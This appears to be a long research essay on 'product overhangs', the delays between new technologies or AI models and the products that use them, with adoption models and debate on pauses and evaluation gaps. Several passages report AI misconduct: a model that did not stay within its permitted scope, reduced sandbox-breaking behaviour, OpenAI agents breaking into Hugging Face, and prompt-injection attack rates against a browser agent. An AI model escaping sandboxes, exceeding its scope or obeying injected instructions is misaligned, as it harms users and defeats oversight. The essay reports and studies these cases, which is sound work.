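Writers can easily pick individual cases that fit their argument, so samples are more useful. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, Enos (1962) studied 35 products and processes, from the spinning jenny to xerography. He measured the time from the earliest conception of each in roughly its commercial form to its first commercial use or sale. The mean was 13.6 years and the median was 8. Three inventions, the fluorescent lamp (79 years), the gyrocompass (56) and the cotton picker (53), account for 39% of the combined time.

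Enos found that the wait tended to be shorter when inventors tried to bring their own ideas to market. It was shortest for mechanical inventions and longest for electronic ones, though he based these comparisons on a casual look at the data.

For the next stage, from launch to sales take-off, Bayus and colleagues give dates for 30 products in the United States, from the sewing machine to the optical disc drive. The median wait was 10 years, and individual waits ranged from two years for the compact disc player to 37 for the electric blanket. Bayus and colleagues argue that new firms and innovation bring take-off forward, and that rapid price cuts may delay it by discouraging firms from entering. Earlier research had found that falling prices speed up take-off.

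This second wait is also partly a wait for a better product. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) argues that sales start low because the first versions of a product are primitive, and rise as new firms enter the market and improve it. The tractor fits this pattern well.

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated a third kind of lag, the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. The average was 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries. Much of that is the time technologies took to reach poorer countries, long after people elsewhere could buy them, so the average is a poor measure of how long anyone waited for a product to exist.

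### Did the waits get shorter?

Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies sooner. The other two samples seem at first to show the same trend, at least for the twentieth century.

| Sample | Group | Number | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enos, invention to first sale | Invented in the 18th century | 5 | 6 years |
| | Invented in the 19th century | 8 | 26 years |
| | Invented from 1900 onwards | 22 | 7.5 years |
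| Bayus and colleagues, launch to take-off | Launched by 1941 | 15 | 19 years |
| | Launched from 1946 onwards | 15 | 8 years |

Enos's five eighteenth-century inventions, all steam engines or spinning machines, reached the market about as quickly as his twentieth-century ones, so his table shows no steady trend. The table is also biased toward short waits among recent inventions. Because Enos published in 1962, he could include an invention from 1940 only if it had reached the market within 22 years. An invention from that year that took 53 years, as the cotton picker did, would have been missing.

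The same bias affects the take-off figures. The electric blanket needed 37 years to take off, and a product launched in 1984 that needed as long could not have been in a study from 2007. One rough correction is to compare only the products that took off within 20 years of launch, which gives a median of 11 years for the eight older products and 7 for the 14 newer ones. So the wait probably shortened, but by much less than the uncorrected fall from 19 years to 8. The newer group also contains many more electronic products, which may have spread faster than household appliances and machinery.

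### Which date counts as the invention?

Enos calls his choice of invention dates for oil refining "quite arbitrary". The Burton process, which made petrol by heating heavier oil under pressure, went into commercial use in 1913. Two English chemists had patented the basic idea in 1889, but in about 1910 Burton specified which part of the crude oil to use and worked out the apparatus. The wait was either 24 years or three, depending on which date counts as the invention. Enos also lists two possible inventions for one other process. Using the later date for both processes reduces the median wait for his nine refining processes from 13 years to nine.

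A long wait can also consist mostly of years when nobody was working on the product. W. W. Odell applied for a patent in 1929 on a method that used a bed of powder kept in motion like a fluid. He proposed using it to make petrol only in 1936, and oil companies did most of the development between 1938 and 1942, largely because they wanted a process that avoided a rival's patents. Of the 13 years that Enos records, about five were spent on engineering. The rest are a poor example of an overhang, because for most of that time nobody had suggested using the method to make petrol.

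These intervals are best read as upper limits on a product overhang, because they include the time it took to make an invention work, find a use for it and make it cheap enough, as well as any time when only a product was missing.

Leaving out failures biases the figures in the opposite direction, because an invention that never reaches the market has no second date. Enos chose his nine refining processes because they had succeeded, and all 30 products in the other sample eventually took off. Some failures were bad ideas, but others may have been good ones that nobody developed. If Enos had found another 35 inventions that never reached a buyer, the median wait for all 70 would have been at least the fluorescent lamp's 79 years.

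## The delay between a new model and a consumer product since 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic announce their releases publicly, so for recent AI products we can measure the wait in days. For each model or ability, the table gives the dates when the developer first showed or described it, when the developer opened API access to it, and when some ordinary customers could use it in a product. The last column counts the days from the first date to the third.

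| Model or ability | First shown | Available to developers | Consumer product | Delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 11 June 2020, by approval | 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT, on GPT-3.5) | 916 |
| GPT-4, text | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023, by waitlist | 14 March 2023 | 0 |
| GPT-4, reading images | 14 March 2023 | 6 November 2023 | 25 September 2023 | 195 |
| Sora, making video | 15 February 2024 | 6 October 2025 (Sora 2) | 9 December 2024 | 298 |
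| GPT-4o, making images | 13 May 2024 | 23 April 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 316 |
| Claude, using a computer | 22 October 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 26 August 2025 (pilot) | 308 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | September 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 9 November 2026 | 0 |
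| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 0 |

The table's date for Fable 5 is the date of its system card, the safety document Anthropic publishes with a model. We assume that access opened the same day, as it did for Fable 5.2.

### Upgrading a product people already have

An existing chatbot or coding agent needs little redesign to use a better model for text and code. OpenAI put GPT-4 and GPT-5 into ChatGPT on the day it announced them. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that GPT-6.2 arrived at the same time in Codex, the API and ChatGPT Work, a mode for longer professional tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, and Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Business customers and subscribers to the $100 and $200 Pro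 plans began to get it the next day.

A delay of zero partly reflects when companies choose to announce their models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before officially announcing it, and could wait to do so until ChatGPT was ready to offer it. A delay of zero therefore shows that product work no longer holds up a launch, but it doesn't measure how long that work takes.

They also apply to the customers who got access first. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* reports that subscribers to the $20 Plus plan waited a few more days for Astra, and then got it in Work and Codex but not in ordinary chat. Free users had never received the previous top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got a lighter one about a month after Sol's launch. OpenAI's list of releases dates the general rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT to 7 October, 34 days after Astra's launch, but free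 users may not have got Astra itself.

Even people with access to Astra faced usage limits. Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* gives OpenAI's estimate of five to 45 messages every five hours on the $20-a-month Plus plan, compared with 100 to 900 on the $200 plan. The Plus plan therefore offered only limited access to subscribers who wanted an agent to work all day.

GPT-6.2 also took longer to reach ordinary chat. Sol, the lighter of the two models, came to chat about a week after Work and Codex, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date*. OpenAI described Sol in chat as "tuned for everyday conversation", so some of that week may have gone into adapting the model.

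### Designing a new kind of product

Sora, GPT-4o's image generation and Claude's computer use each took about ten months to reach consumers. Claude Code took about eight months, counting from the release of the model it first ran on. A chat window was poorly suited to these abilities. Someone making a video needs to trim and rearrange clips, and someone who lets an agent use a browser needs to be able to see what it is doing and stop it.

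But the models changed during each of these waits, so the ten months aren't all product overhang. In December 2024, OpenAI released Sora Turbo, which it said was much faster than the model it had shown in February. Speed matters to a consumer video service because it affects how long users wait and how much each clip costs to make. In its March 2025 post on image generation, OpenAI partly credited heavy further training for the results. Outside companies couldn't have ended either wait sooner, because OpenAI gave developers access to these abilities only after consumers had them.

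Computer use is a better test, since Anthropic offered it to any developer from the first day. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its model scored only 14.9% on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks on which people score 70% to 75%. Claude Sonnet 4, the current model by the August 2025 pilot, scored 42.2%. Most of the delay was probably due to waiting for a model that worked well enough.

Safety concerns also caused some of the delay. Web pages can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack an agent, which is called prompt injection. When Anthropic began the pilot, a Chrome extension for 1,000 subscribers, it reported that these attacks had succeeded in 23.6% of its tests without new protections and 11.2% with them. Anthropic kept the pilot small because the lower rate was still too high for a general release.

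GPT-4's ability to read images is the clearest case of a model being able to do something before a product let people use it. OpenAI said it had finished training this version of the model in 2022. From March 2023, Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, was testing it to describe photos. Other users waited more than six months. OpenAI spent part of that time working on risks, such as people using the model to identify strangers from photos. A photo button would not have taken six months to design, so much of the delay was deliberate even in this case.

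Product teams now also have to keep up with much more frequent model releases. From GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 to GPT-6.2 on 17 November, OpenAI launched new language models six times, or once every 26 days on average. At that rate, a team that needed 308 days to design a product, as with computer use, would see about a dozen launches. TechRadar reports that OpenAI will remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT and Codex on 23 December, 167 days after its launch. A new kind of product will therefore almost never launch on the model its designers started with.

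### How much the start date matters

Each delay depends on when we start counting, sometimes enough to change the conclusion.

| Product | Early start | Delay | Late start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-3 paper | 916 days | End of the API waitlist | 377 days |
| GPT-4 in ChatGPT | End of training | About 7 months | Announcement | 0 days |
| GPT-4o's image generation | First examples | 316 days | Developer access | None: the product came 29 days earlier |
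| GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT | First description | 28 days | Launch to selected organisations | 1 day |

The late dates are better for judging whether outside developers missed an opportunity, because developers could not build on a model before they had access to it. The early dates are better for measuring how long the public went without an ability that already existed. Because the left side of the table gives longer delays than the right, someone could pick dates to support either view of how far products lag behind models.

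The choice of end date can matter just as much. Anthropic didn't extend its Chrome agent to all subscribers on its most expensive individual plan until November 2025, and counting to that date would make the delay 398 days instead of 308. The delay is shorter if another company's product counts, because OpenAI's Operator, which used a different model, gave some consumers a similar ability 93 days after Anthropic's announcement.

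Some delays remain under any reasonable choice of dates. Sora and GPT-4o's image generation reached consumers most of a year after their first public examples, and neither delay can be counted from a later developer release because developers didn't get access before consumers. For upgrades to chat products, the delay from announcement to release is days at most.

### Access that companies withheld in 2026

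In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had a similar model. About two months later, it released Fable 5 to the public alongside a restricted model, Mythos 5. The public therefore waited about two months if Fable 5, with its safeguards, counts as equivalent to Mythos Preview, and longer if it doesn't.

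Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two November versions are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Since the weights are the same and anyone can buy the interface, the difference in what people can do with the two versions comes from permission.

When a Fable user asks for something like an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), a classifier blocks the request and an older model answers instead. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the earlier blocks were for cybersecurity.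 If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, the old classifiers had been blocking a lot of harmless work, and that part of the gap was a fault in the product.

Product design can also make a restricted ability available more safely. Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security even if Anthropic hasn't approved them to use the model directly. Claude Security scans code for flaws and tracks whether someone fixes them. It gives defenders much of the model's benefit without an open text box where a user could ask for an attack on somebody else's system.

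Anthropic also limited the model's gains in some kinds of AI research, such as improving the design of language models, but it did so during training. Help Net Security reports that the model performs at roughly the same level as Opus 5.5 in those areas. This limit doesn't count as a product overhang under the fixed-weights test.

Companies can also withdraw a model after releasing it. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, notes that government directives forced Anthropic to withdraw earlier Fable and Mythos models. The same-day release of Fable 5 in the table therefore doesn't show whether customers could rely on having it a month later.

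OpenAI's restrictions on Astra followed a similar course. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the July attack in which the company's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face as a reason for stronger safeguards.

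OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave no earlier target date, so we can't tell how many of the 28 days in the table were due to those tests.

The safeguards caused problems for people doing unrelated work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might flag legitimate activity as misuse. ChatGPT and Codex users may be able to review the flagged action, but a task running through the API stops. A mistaken flag would therefore do more harm to a start-up whose agent runs unattended for hours on the API than to a person using ChatGPT.

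The release of GPT-6.2 widened the gap between what the model could do in cybersecurity and what the product let people do. In a test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, the new Astra ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI tightened its default restrictions in response, and acknowledges that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. A better interface would not have closed the gap, because these restrictions would still apply.

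GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case, because its fault was in the model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI cancelled the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope. OpenAI later released lighter GPT-6.1 models and then, on 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 Astra was in effect the replacement, the public waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned. Tighter controls in the harness might have contained some of the bad behaviour, but customers who give an agent their company's files need it to stay within its instructions.

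In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (TNW, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*). Many include proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians can study the papers, but they can't give the model their own problems or find out how often it fails. The model writes text, so OpenAI could presumably have put it in ChatGPT as quickly as it did GPT-5. It was unavailable because OpenAI had not decided to release it, whether the reason was safety, running costs or unfinished work.

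Companies might also withhold models for profit. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that a developer with a narrow lead could earn more by keeping its best model for its own products than by selling access to competitors. The essay notes that this would destroy most of the developer's API revenue, and quotes Altman rejecting the idea: "I want to put that in everyone's hands." There is little sign of this yet, since OpenAI and Anthropic still sell their main public models through APIs. If they stopped, only the developer's own staff could notice and fill a product gap, and in the case of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's staff had already moved on to the next model.

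## Whether product overhangs make AI's effects arrive in steps

Delays between a model and the products that use it may affect how suddenly AI changes people's lives, as well as when. If models gain abilities for two years that no product offers, a good product could make two years of progress available at once. People would then see a jump even though the models had improved steadily.

### When a backlog produces a step

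Suppose models become able to do five more useful tasks each month, but for 24 months no product offers any of them. By then 120 tasks are waiting. A company then releases a product that covers them all, and people start using half of the remaining tasks every *h* months. After *t* months the number in use is

120 × (1 − 2^(−*t*/*h*)).

| Time to take up half of what remains (*h*) | In use after 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
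|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 60 | 90 | 112 | 120 |
| 12 months | 19 | 35 | 60 | 90 |
| 36 months | 7 | 13 | 25 | 44 |

In the top row, people go from using AI for none of these tasks to using it for nearly all of them within a year, which is a clear step. In the bottom row, they take up about two tasks a month, more slowly than the models became able to do them. The overhang was the same size in both cases, so the speed of adoption determines whether there is a step.

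Whether uptake comes in a burst also depends on how long the product takes to arrive. Suppose models gain *g* tasks a month, the product arrives after *T* months, and people need *h* months to take up half of the remaining tasks. People then start by taking up *g* × *T* × 0.69/*h* tasks a month, which is faster than *g* only if *T* is more than about 1.44 times *h*. If *h* is 36 months, there is a burst only if the product takes more than four years to arrive.

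ChatGPT's product overhang lasted nine months at most, so it could have caused a burst only where *h* was below about six months. *h* may be that short for people trying a free chatbot, but it doesn't seem to be for work. In the US surveys, the share of working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about 21 months. If that share levels off at 10%, *h* is about two and a half years, and if at 20%, about eight years.

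The example treats all tasks as equally valuable and independent. In practice, an agent that can read invoices and match payments may be of little use until it can also file the accounts. When several abilities depend on one missing part, adding that part makes them all useful at once, so a step is more likely. However, companies rarely release everything in one product, and a series of smaller launches spreads out the effect.

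### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the economic value of AI might jump. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he used "unhobbling" for improvements that let a model use more of the ability it already has. His examples include chain-of-thought prompting, tools, agent harnesses and RLHF. On METR's agent tasks at the time, GPT-4 scored 5% with only its original training and 20% in the version OpenAI released. Better tuning, tools and harnesses then raised its score to nearly 40%.

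The rise from 5% to 40% shows that people could get much more out of GPT-4 without repeating the expensive part of its training. But some of the changes behind it alter the weights, so it doesn't show how much a new product alone could have added.

Aschenbrenner thought the models of 2024 were still badly hobbled. They had no long-term memory, couldn't use a computer, and could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens. He compared that to a few minutes of a person's work, and millions of tokens to several months. He suspected that a little reinforcement learning might be enough to teach a model to plan and correct itself over millions of tokens. He was right about the direction, since developers have added reasoning, computer use and long-running agents. But they repeatedly retrained their models to add these abilities, so by the fixed-weights test much of the improvement was ordinary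 progress in models.

His argument for a jump is about adoption. He expected that firms would need to do a lot of tedious work to fit the early models into their business, and that they would still be doing it when a "drop-in remote worker" arrived, an agent that could join a company much as a new employee does. Firms could adopt this agent easily, so "the jump in economic value generated could be somewhat discontinuous".

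In the example above, this would be a sudden fall in *h*. With an *h* of 36 months, people use AI for 25 of the 120 tasks after a year, leaving 95. If a new product then cuts *h* to three months, people start using AI for another 89 in the second year. The models could already do those tasks and products already offered them, so the jump would come from ending an adoption overhang.

Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life*, in Second Thoughts, suggests two reasons why adoption might speed up like this. AI may be flexible enough to adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. Bold early adopters might also out-compete cautious firms. Newman offers these as arguments that people who expect fast change might make and doesn't claim that either has happened.

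His own account of AI's speed in 2026 concerns a different overhang. In Second Thoughts, he argues that AI took off after ChatGPT because most of what it needed already existed. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, large amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had moved to computers. The chips and text helped companies build models quickly. Only the move to computers matters much for adoption, because an agent can start work on files that are already on a computer.

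Newman expects some of these advantages to run out. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, yet Anthropic still has frequent outages, and some of its attempts to free up capacity have accidentally made Claude Code worse. A shortage of computing capacity makes the effects of a new ability arrive more gradually, because the supplier can't serve every customer at once.

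### Speed limits at every stage

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to be gradual even if models improve quickly. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* list "speed limits at every stage". The first is that researchers crowd around the same ideas. Developers then have to make an ability reliable enough for a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Releasing a long-awaited product removes only one of these delays, and the later ones determine *h*.

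*Lab vs. Life* argues that companies often have to put a product into use to improve it, and compares two AI systems. AlphaZero took three hours to become better at chess than any person, because it could learn by playing against itself. Waymo's self-driving cars still couldn't carry passengers on motorways or in snow after about twenty years of development, because each version needed trials on real roads. When abilities develop through use, as Waymo's did, few of them build up unused. A backlog is more likely in programming, which is more like chess than driving because a computer can run the code and check the result.

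In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the parts of a job AI speeds up are seldom the bottlenecks. Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time a firm needs to deliver a new feature, and the rest goes on meetings, approvals and testing. An agent that writes the code instantly cuts the total by only 30%. Even known problems can stay unsolved for decades. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

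Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI adoption feels faster than earlier waves of technology, and that this isn't just an illusion. People who heard about the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and connections faster. A new chatbot feature reaches everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use AI for something, and they mostly decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor think immediate access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. If so, a widespread feeling that everything has suddenly changed is weak evidence that AI's effects have arrived in a step.

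The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of very rapid change, thinks these limits will stop mattering. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop and become capable enough to disprove claims about what it can't do. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles are outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. But they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if such a loop occurs. The history of product overhangs can't settle this dispute, because such a jump would come from new models.

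### The change in programming at the end of 2025

Many programmers say they have already experienced such a step. In a February 2026 post that Willison reproduces, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The writer Paul Ford says in a New York Times essay, quoted by Willison (2026), that Claude Code suddenly got much better in November and that he has since been finishing projects he had put aside a decade or more earlier.

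This change followed a new model rather than a new product, though it looks like the end of a product overhang. Claude Code had been available since February 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Karpathy credits the models' higher quality and persistence. *November Inflection* quotes Willison's explanation that the models became slightly better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line". It adds that the Christmas break gave busy people a couple of weeks to try them, which may be why some remember the change as happening in December.

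The AutoGPT arithmetic shows how a small improvement could have this effect without a backlog building up first. Raising an agent's reliability from 99% to 99.5% per step lifts its success rate on 100-step jobs from 37% to 61%. A programmer who uses an agent only when it succeeds more than half the time would then start using it for these jobs.

The fixed-weights test can distinguish such a threshold from an overhang. Opus 4.5 did well even in the very simple mini-SWE-agent, which suggests a threshold, although Anthropic was updating Claude Code throughout.

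Claude Code still made the step sharper because it already existed, so programmers could use Opus 4.5 in it on the day the model came out. If they had needed to wait a year for a suitable harness, the change would have come later and might have been larger, because the models would have kept improving in the meantime. When products are built for the next model, as Cherny advises, users therefore get the benefit of any jump in the model's usefulness as soon as it is released.

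### One company's revenue against the whole economy

Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than the company had planned. In October 2025, it expected its annualized revenue to reach $9 billion by the end of the year and aimed for $20 billion to $26 billion in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion*. It took in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone, equivalent to $46 billion a year. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* notes that the quarter's revenue was more than twice the total for 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

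The table is based on Anthropic's IPO filing. Second-quarter and half-year revenue come from Asianet Newsable's *AI Firm Anthropic Files for IPO Following Sharp Revenue Growth Surge*, and the nine-month total comes from Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The other quarters are calculated by subtraction, so the third-quarter figures are approximate.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth since the previous quarter |
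|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.4 billion | |
| April–June 2025 | $0.8 billion | 2.1-fold |
| July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | 1.7-fold |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 1.9-fold a quarter, over two quarters |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 2.4-fold |
| July–September 2026 | $16.7 billion | 1.4-fold |

Revenue was already doubling roughly every quarter in early 2025, as the last column shows, and the best quarter was only somewhat faster than the others. The rise in early 2026 looks sudden only on a chart in dollars. The best quarter came about six months after Opus 4.5, which would fit a jump in usefulness that customers took two quarters to act on. But Anthropic also released Cowork and several new models in that time, and quarterly totals wouldn't show a jump that took place within a few weeks.

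Anthropic credits its growth to demand for its models, more use by large firms, and products such as Claude Code and Cowork. Existing customers seem to account for most of the growth, since they were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, while third-quarter revenue grew about 12-fold. Firms that have already connected Claude to their systems can increase their use far more quickly than a new customer can start, so *h* may be short for them and long for everyone else.

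National statistics show no such surge. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed in spring 2026 that GDP growth had been average and unemployment was below 5%. Employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable to automation. Thompson concluded that the economy so far looked as it would with an ordinary general-purpose technology.

These two sets of facts are consistent because Anthropic's revenue is still tiny compared with the world economy. Its third-quarter revenue, annualized, is about $67 billion, or 0.06% of the $118 trillion that Mint gives for world GDP in 2025. If Anthropic's customers got value worth ten times what they paid, that value would equal only 0.6% of world GDP.

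Estimates based on working hours also suggest a modest productivity gain. *Lab vs. Life* cites a 2024 estimate that Americans used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The estimate implies that AI makes each of those hours 25% more productive. At that rate, the 6.3% of hours in the latest survey would give a gain of about 1.6%, or less than half a percentage point a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so the national figures count against a large step but not a modest one.

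Steps in separate industries can also disappear when economists add them together. Suppose an economy has 20 equally large industries, and each becomes 20% more productive in a single year. If they all improve in the same year, the economy jumps by 20%. If one improves each year, the economy grows by an extra 1% a year for two decades, and the total looks smooth even though workers in every industry went through an upheaval. In the real economy, programming was one of the first industries to change. A jump in the total would require something that works in many industries at once, such as Aschenbrenner's drop-in worker.

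### Abilities that a safety test misses

Misuse is more likely than economic growth to arrive in steps. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute) that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A hospital that wants to use AI to find flaws in its software may need a budget, a contract and trained staff, while a criminal needs only a working method. For the same ability, *h* could be years for the hospital and days for the criminal.

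This makes it important to know before a release what a model can do, but an elicitation overhang makes that hard. Suppose a company will release a model only if the model succeeds at a dangerous task in fewer than 20% of attempts. In tests it succeeds in 12%, so the company releases it. Six months later, somebody finds a harness that raises the rate to 30%. The weights haven't changed and the testers made no mistake, but the company based its decision on a figure that was too low. Starace's 28-point gap between harnesses shows that a change this large is possible on some tests.

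Some people who work on AI safety think this overhang is a serious and growing danger. Companies move on to the next model before anyone has thoroughly explored the current one. Rules that require a company to stop when a model reaches some dangerous level assume that tests reveal roughly what the model can do. If they don't, the model may be well past the limit before a test shows that it has reached it. The problem is also awkward to study, because a method that gets more out of an old model will probably work on new ones too.

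Others reply that the gap has probably shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. Developers now use reinforcement learning to draw out abilities that once needed clever prompts. Performance on tasks that models have practised, such as programming, also gives a rough upper limit for messier tasks that developers have worked on less. Spending far more on computing might bring a model to the level expected six to twelve months later, but would be impractically expensive. One test of the gap is whether the best model of a year ago could match today's if it had the best possible prompts and harness. Sceptics doubt it could, because improving a harness has often gained less than waiting six months for better training.

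The sceptics seem to be right about ordinary commercial tasks, where developers have strong reasons to get the most out of a model. Their argument is weaker for dangerous abilities. Companies don't train models to be as helpful as possible to someone making a biological weapon, so a good programming score is weak evidence of how much help a determined user could get with one. Some who doubt that the overall gap is growing still think moderate effort might make models much more useful for this purpose. An upper limit based on known techniques also can't rule out larger gains from unknown ones.

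A missed ability matters most when the weights are public. A company that runs its own model can add a classifier, change the harness or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards or train the model further. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the risks of today's leading models to come eventually from open models on consumer hardware unless someone intervenes. A developer of open weights needs a larger safety margin in testing to allow for every technique that may be discovered later.

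Kapoor and Narayanan agree that misuse is a risk, but argue against relying on restrictions to prevent it. They say that rivals can match the leading models within months, and that a defence that depends on restricting access to a few models fails all at once. Narayanan claims in his slides that such restrictions make shocks "much more sudden" when they do happen. In effect, a restriction creates a deliberate overhang that ends when a rival releases an equivalent model.

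That warning is fair when nobody uses the delay from a restriction to prepare. It applies less when defenders get the model first, as with Claude Mythos Preview. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that good pre-release testing could give defenders more time in this way.

### What would happen during a pause

If companies stopped training new models, people would keep finding uses for the existing ones. The columnist in The National welcomes a slowdown, arguing that it would give firms time to redesign their work around the AI they already have, and that they would have "an enormous backlog" of worthwhile projects even if development stopped tomorrow. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said companies might have to slow down for safety, to give "enough time for society to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

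How long the pause would need to be again depends on *h*. People need about 3.3 times *h* to take up 90% of a backlog. If *h* is three months, a pause of ten months would be enough. If *h* is 36 months, the pause would have to last ten years, and after one year people would have taken up only about a fifth of the backlog. A short pause could therefore help a security team that can act quickly, but would do little for a firm that has to retrain staff and replace systems.

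*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* includes a proposal to stop and restart AI progress repeatedly. Developers would pause until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing models, and ideally that society knew how to respond to them, before moving on to the next level. Models would then improve in deliberate steps, with time to adjust between them. However, people might never agree that they understood a model well enough to continue.

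A pause might also let risk build up in two ways. First, existing models could become more capable than they appeared when the pause began. Nobody now spends years getting the most out of one model. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, is one of the last that thousands of researchers worked on for years. In a long pause, people who now build new models would have reason to give today's models the same attention. Some researchers think it plausible that today's models could eventually automate most AI research as a result. Others consider it unlikely, and nobody has tested it.

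Second, chips and training methods would keep improving, so the first models trained after the pause could be much better than the last ones before it. This is a hardware overhang combined with unused research, and better products wouldn't reduce it. A ban on only the largest training runs would let most research continue, so much of the jump in capability would remain. A ban on all AI research would leave mainly the improvement in chips, but it would be far harder to enforce. Supporters of a pause answer that it should end only when developers know how to train the next models safely, which would make a jump less dangerous.

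Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much progress would continue without new models. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asks, but does not answer, how much economic growth and capability would be lost over one year, five years or longer if models at the level of Fable or Astra were the last. In his scenario, developers can still improve harnesses, firms can still reorganise, and each team can fine-tune the models using perhaps a hundredth of the original computing power each year. Researchers could start to estimate the loss by freezing a current model, letting several teams improve everything around it for a year, and comparing the results with the new models released in the meantime.
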